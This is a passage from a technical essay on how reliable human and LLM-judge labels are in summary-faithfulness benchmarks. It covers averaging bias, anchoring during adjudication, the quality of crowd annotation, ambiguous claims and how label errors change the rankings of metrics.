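| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

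The mean fits better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on each of the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency averaging bias.

Small gaps don't rule the bias out. If people applied the strict rule and the judge were perfect, the minimum would correlate with their labels at exactly 1, but the mean would not be far behind. For summaries of $M$ sentences, each faithful with probability $p$ independently of the others, its correlation would be

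$$\rho_{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{M p^{M-1}}{1+p+\dots+p^{M-1}}}$$

With three sentences and $p = 0.9$, this is 0.95. In the paper's simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the simulated labels followed the averaging rule.

### Mistakes by the judges

A simpler explanation for the mean's lead is that a judge's mistakes distort the minimum more. If a judge wrongly flags 15% of faithful sentences, a faithful eight-sentence summary has only a 27% chance ($0.85^8$) of having no sentence flagged. Its minimum is then usually wrong, while its mean falls only to about 0.85.

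Zhang and colleagues try to rule this out by calculating how often a judge could be wrong before the mean would overtake the minimum for strict raters. The limit is 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On the other two benchmarks, their formula gives no limit below 50%. They labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark themselves and estimated that the judges were wrong on 10% to 29% of sentences, always below the relevant limit. They state that the confidence intervals are below the limits too, but in their detailed figures for AggreFact-CNN, all five intervals extend past 17.5%, the highest to 26%.

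The calculation also assumes that a judge misses errors as often as it raises false alarms. But the prompt told the judges to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt, which encourages false alarms.

The two benchmarks with the clearest results also have the most serious problems. HaluEval assumed that the original reference summaries were faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful versions, so its labels don't come from annotators. Judges' scores on HaluEval therefore can't show how people weigh errors.

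The authors found that 54% of the AggreFact-Other sentences they checked were unclear or fragmentary, often because the software had split the text badly. They left these sentences out when they estimated the error rates, but the judges had to label every fragment, and a single rejected fragment makes the minimum 0.

The calculation also treats sentences as independent, which they may not be in short answers. If half of a set of two-sentence answers were wholly supported and the other half wholly unsupported, the strict rule and the averaging rule would agree on the label for every answer. Yet with a judge that is wrong on 20% of sentences, the mean of the judge's sentence scores would correlate with that label at 0.73 and the minimum at only 0.63. The mean does better here because it combines two noisy readings of the same thing.

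One of the paper's own checks supports the same conclusion. It includes taking the maximum of the sentence scores, which would accept a summary if even one sentence were faithful. No sensible rater follows this rule, but on AggreFact-Other the maximum fits the human labels better than the minimum for all five judges, and better than the mean for two of them. We would expect this if the judges were flagging too much.

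### Sentences that all five judges flagged

The manual review is better evidence. For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues reviewed up to 25 summaries that had a "faithful" label but contained a sentence that all five judges had flagged.

| Benchmark | "Faithful" summaries with such a sentence | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
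| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Some of these errors are beyond dispute. One SummEval summary says Barcelona are six points clear, when the article says the team's manager is six games from winning the title. Others are hardly statements about the source. Three of the four DiverSumm errors shown in the paper are leftover text, such as "This report will be updated as events warrant."

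Hiding the judges' labels on the review page did little to prevent bias, because the reviewer saw only sentences that all five judges had flagged. Mixing in unflagged sentences would have shown how often the reviewer found errors without knowing which sentences the judges had flagged. On AggreFact-CNN, the confirmed errors amount to less than 2% of the summaries labelled faithful. This is a lower bound, because errors that even one judge missed were not reviewed.

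The review shows that people accepted summaries containing errors, but not that they did so by averaging. They may have overlooked the errors. A rater who tries to reject every summary with an error, but overlooks half of all errors, will accept 50% of summaries with one error, 25% of those with two and about 13% of those with three. Acceptance falls as errors increase, as it would if the rater were giving partial credit. Overlooked errors are the more likely cause for much of AggreFact-CNN. More than a third of its summaries come from collections in which annotators marked individual errors, and the benchmark's creators then counted any summary with a marked error as inconsistent. Those annotators could not have averaged, because they never gave an overall verdict.

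The fix depends on the cause. Clearer instructions might stop raters from giving partial credit, but catching overlooked errors requires more time, smaller units of text or a second reader.

Smaller units don't remove the problem completely. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two collections with human labels for single sentences, after a model had split each sentence into about five claims. The mean again fitted the human labels better for all five judges on both collections. But when they reviewed 20 sentences that people had accepted but all five judges had faulted, they confirmed only 9 of the errors. One of the 9 was a reference to Resolution 20-0386 where the source has 21-0386.

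### Settling conflicts between labels and models

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) looked for both summaries wrongly labelled faithful and summaries wrongly labelled unfaithful. They used SummEval and QAGS-C, a set of 235 news summaries in which three people had labelled each sentence. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary, gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words they found. Both models agreed with the original label on 82.6% of the QAGS-C summaries and 84.8% of the SummEval ones.

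Two adjudicators then reviewed all 41 conflicts in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. Where both models contradicted the label, the adjudicators' final decision agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 on SummEval (87%).

The adjudicators behind these apparently strong results for the models were two of the paper's authors, who saw the original label and both models' reasons before deciding. They also used their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussing a case, a majority vote of five labels decided it: their own two, the original one and the two models'. So when both models disagreed with the original label and the adjudicators were still split, the models' label always won by three votes to two.

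The adjudicators agreed on 36 of the 41 QAGS-C cases and 83 of the 100 SummEval cases, so the vote decided at most 5 cases in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval. If all of those were wins for both models, reversing them in favor of the original label would lower the models' share to 48% on QAGS-C and 60% on SummEval. The true effect of the vote is probably much smaller.

Seeing the models' reasons may have a larger effect. The paper's percentages can be converted into counts of final decisions that a summary contained an error.

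| Before adjudication | QAGS-C: final decision "error" | SummEval: final decision "error" |
|---|---|---|
| Both models report an error, the label doesn't | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Only one model reports an error | 20 of 20 | 31 of 37 |
| The label reports an error, neither model does | 5 of 11 | 8 of 29 |

The final decision was "error" in 94 of the 101 cases where at least one model had quoted an error and explained it, but in only 13 of the 40 where the sole evidence of an error was the original label, which came with no explanation. The models may have been right, but their explanations may also have anchored the adjudicators, as GPT-4o's labels seem to have done at TREC. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021), a paper on linking names to encyclopedia entries, makes the general point that verifying a model's answer is a very different task from producing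 a label independently.

The models' higher accuracy after the review is also weak evidence that the new labels are better. Against the corrected QAGS-C labels, GPT-5 Mini rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini from 87.7% to 96.2%. Settling each of the 41 conflicts at random would have raised both to about 91.3% on average, because each model started out wrong in most of the conflicts and would have become right in half of them. GPT-5 Mini's gain is therefore no evidence that the new labels are better. Gemini's gain is larger than chance would give, but Gemini also reported errors more readily, which would have helped its score because the adjudicators tended to accept reported errors.

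### Rechecking without seeing the answers

At TREC, the person who rechecked disagreements labelled them from scratch. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took the same precaution with four of the datasets in *TRUE*. Four models, each with several prompts, labelled 160 texts from each dataset. Two authors then relabelled the texts on which the models' combined verdict differed from the original label. They saw the texts in random order, without the original label or the models' verdict.

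| Dataset | Models disagree with the label (%) | Label wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XSum study (summaries) | 39.4 | 16.9 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4 | 21.2 |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5 | 6.2 |

The models were right in about 46% of the disagreements, a far smaller share than in the adjudication study. This study also used older models and different texts, so we can't attribute the whole difference to hiding the answers. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong, close to the 71% for QAGS-C. Confident disagreement by several models therefore seems to be a good way to find bad labels, but it shouldn't determine the correct label.

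In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) show that model suggestions can both help and mislead annotators. They collected 96 summaries of short stories from Reddit and had several groups check them. One group saw possible errors suggested by GPT-4 before labelling each summary. The final answer key combined the errors found by the ordinary annotators, by three of the authors, and by the group with suggestions, after the authors had removed that group's false alarms. By this key, 60 of the summaries are unfaithful. The group with suggestions found 50 of them, the authors 43 and the ordinary annotators 35. But the group with suggestions also rejected 15 faithful summaries. In one story, a curse on a father also ruins his daughter Hope's life, and a GPT-4 suggestion convinced annotators that it was wrong to call Hope a victim of the curse.

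Those 35 came from annotators who had labelled each sentence separately and agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85. The annotators still missed 25 of the 60. In one summary, the same man rejects and insults a woman, but in the story the man's husband insults her.

### How reliable crowd labels are

The choice of labellers can matter more than any of this. In a first test on the same 96 summaries, Subbiah and colleagues asked four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a general crowdsourcing site, whether each was faithful. A summary passed if at least three said yes, and 97% passed. The figure was 64% with freelancers from Upwork and 45% when the authors did the task themselves. Researchers who used only the Mechanical Turk workers would have concluded that language models had almost solved story summarization.

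Nahum and colleagues found much the same on 400 texts from *TRUE*. Three Mechanical Turk workers per text had a kappa of 0.07, even after the researchers removed obviously careless work. The two experts had a kappa of 0.49 on the texts they relabelled, which rose to 0.85 after discussion. GPT-4 had a kappa of 0.71 across four prompts, but this shows only that one model answers consistently, since it can repeat the same mistake under every prompt.

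A different question format can help a little. In best-worst scaling, raters pick the best and worst of four items, which settles five of the six possible comparisons. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found that, with the same number of annotations, the method was more reliable than ratings for judging how positive or negative a phrase is. In the crowd experiment by Tang and colleagues, it did better than a five-point scale at ranking systems only on CNN/Daily Mail.

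This is partly because workers differed more in how they used the scale on CNN/Daily Mail. The ranges of scores that two workers gave overlapped by 67% on average there, compared with 88% on XSum, so differences in their standards mattered more.

However, best-worst scaling doesn't make judgements of individual summaries reliable. Workers gave different ranks to 75% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, compared with about 84% if three workers had chosen at random. A steady ranking of systems therefore doesn't justify treating these choices as correct labels for individual texts.

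Another approach is to average many small judgements into one score. In *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), three people labelled every clause of a long summary as supported or not, and the share of supported clauses was the summary's score. On a 100-point scale, the annotators' scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 7.8, compared with 14.0 when people rated whole summaries. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. Labelling only half the clauses gave nearly the same ranking of summaries (a Kendall correlation of 0.89 with the full labels).

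Some of the gain is automatic, because averaging many yes-or-no answers evens out individual mistakes. But clause labels are more useful than one overall score, since researchers can compute either the mean or the minimum from them. Anyone who wants the strict rule can take the minimum afterwards, rather than relying on annotators to apply the rule in their heads.

### When both labels are reasonable

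Atasoy and colleagues also cite an argument by the researcher Barbara Plank that much variation in labels is natural and that researchers should model it instead of suppressing it. This differs from the cases so far, in which disagreement meant that somebody was wrong. On Plank's view, if 12 of 20 careful readers accept a sentence as faithful, the right label is 60%, not "faithful". The study of hotel highlights used a similar measure, the share of people who had found an error.

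One example comes from a summary about a Russian jet that Turkey shot down. The article says that the jet "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", and the summary says that the airspace was Syrian. Whether this is an error depends on what "its" refers to. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives such sentences a separate label, "ambiguous". It uses another label, "out-dependent", for sentences that follow from the source only with outside knowledge. For example, an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus mentions his six green jackets, and the summary says that he won the Masters six times. This follows only if the reader knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket.

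Of the 2,044 sentences they labelled, about 9% were out-dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. This suggests that most unclear cases depend on outside knowledge rather than ambiguous wording. A clear rule on how much readers may assume would settle most out-dependent cases, whereas a distribution of labels would mainly reflect differences in readers' background knowledge. The share of ambiguous sentences may be underestimated, though, because there were only two annotators, both were specialists in language processing, and they reviewed each other's work.

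In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found other kinds of ambiguity more often. They took 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks and had two people inspect the 344 on which a language model had made a good case against the label. They judged 117 labels wrong (6.7% of the total) and 159 claims ambiguous (9.1%), and the model was wrong about the other 68. In 38% of the ambiguous claims, the document was incomplete or indirect, for example giving only part of a person's name. Another 30% had unclear wording, 20% required outside knowledge and 10% depended on rounding. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered out many unclear claims and had only 344 of the 1,749 inspected.

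Keeping every label makes sense only if the raters read carefully. A 60–40 split may reflect an ambiguous sentence if the raters are experts, but it is mostly noise if they are workers with a kappa of 0.07. Discussion can help separate ambiguity from error, since people usually correct their label when someone points out a mistake they missed. The two experts in Nahum and colleagues' study agreed on 76% of texts before discussion and 93% after. Some of the remaining 7% may be ambiguous. However, people also defer to more confident colleagues, so discussion can remove real disagreement too.

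### What wrong labels do to rankings

Random label errors have little effect on a ranking of metrics. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a metric that is right 90% of the time will appear right 82% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time will appear right 74% of the time. Both scores fall, but the order stays correct. The order can change when a metric makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

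Suppose that 50 of 100 three-sentence summaries have no errors, 30 have one unsupported sentence and 20 are completely unsupported. Suppose also that the annotators accept any summary that is mostly right.

| Metric | Agreement with the annotators | Agreement with the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every error and applies the strict rule | 70% | 100% |
| Finds every error but accepts mostly correct summaries | 100% | 70% |

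A benchmark with these labels would rank the second metric first, although it accepts 30 unfaithful summaries. Such labels may favour metrics like SummaC-ZS, which average over sentences. A metric trained on them would also learn to miss single errors.

Incomplete labels can also make a metric look as good as an expert. In Subbiah and colleagues' study, the best automatic method split each summary into claims and had GPT-4 check them. Measured against the ordinary annotators' labels, its balanced accuracy was 67.1%, close to the 68.7% for the authors' own labels. Against the fuller answer key, the method scored 65.3% and the authors' labels scored 85.8%. This second comparison favors the authors because their labels were part of the key, but the method still missed almost half of the hard-to-find errors.

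Corrected labels have changed other rankings too. In Nahum and colleagues' test, GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine models, and its ROC AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth. When Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous claims, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) acknowledge that their study of metrics assumes LLM-AggreFact's labels are accurate and mostly unambiguous, and they leave testing this assumption to later work.

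These new rankings are biased too, because both groups rechecked only labels that language models had disputed. Most corrections were therefore bound to favor models of that kind, as with the coin toss. As at TREC, mistakes that the models shared with the annotators went unreviewed.

Selection also explains why OpenAI's o1 had a macro-F1 of only 9.4 on Seo and colleagues' ambiguous claims, below even the small Llama 3.1 8B at 13.5. Every claim in that set was included because a large language model had disagreed with its label, so similar models were almost certain to score badly. MiniCheck, which works differently, came first with 30.9. Rechecking a random sample of the undisputed labels as well, with the models' answers hidden, would show how many errors this kind of review misses.
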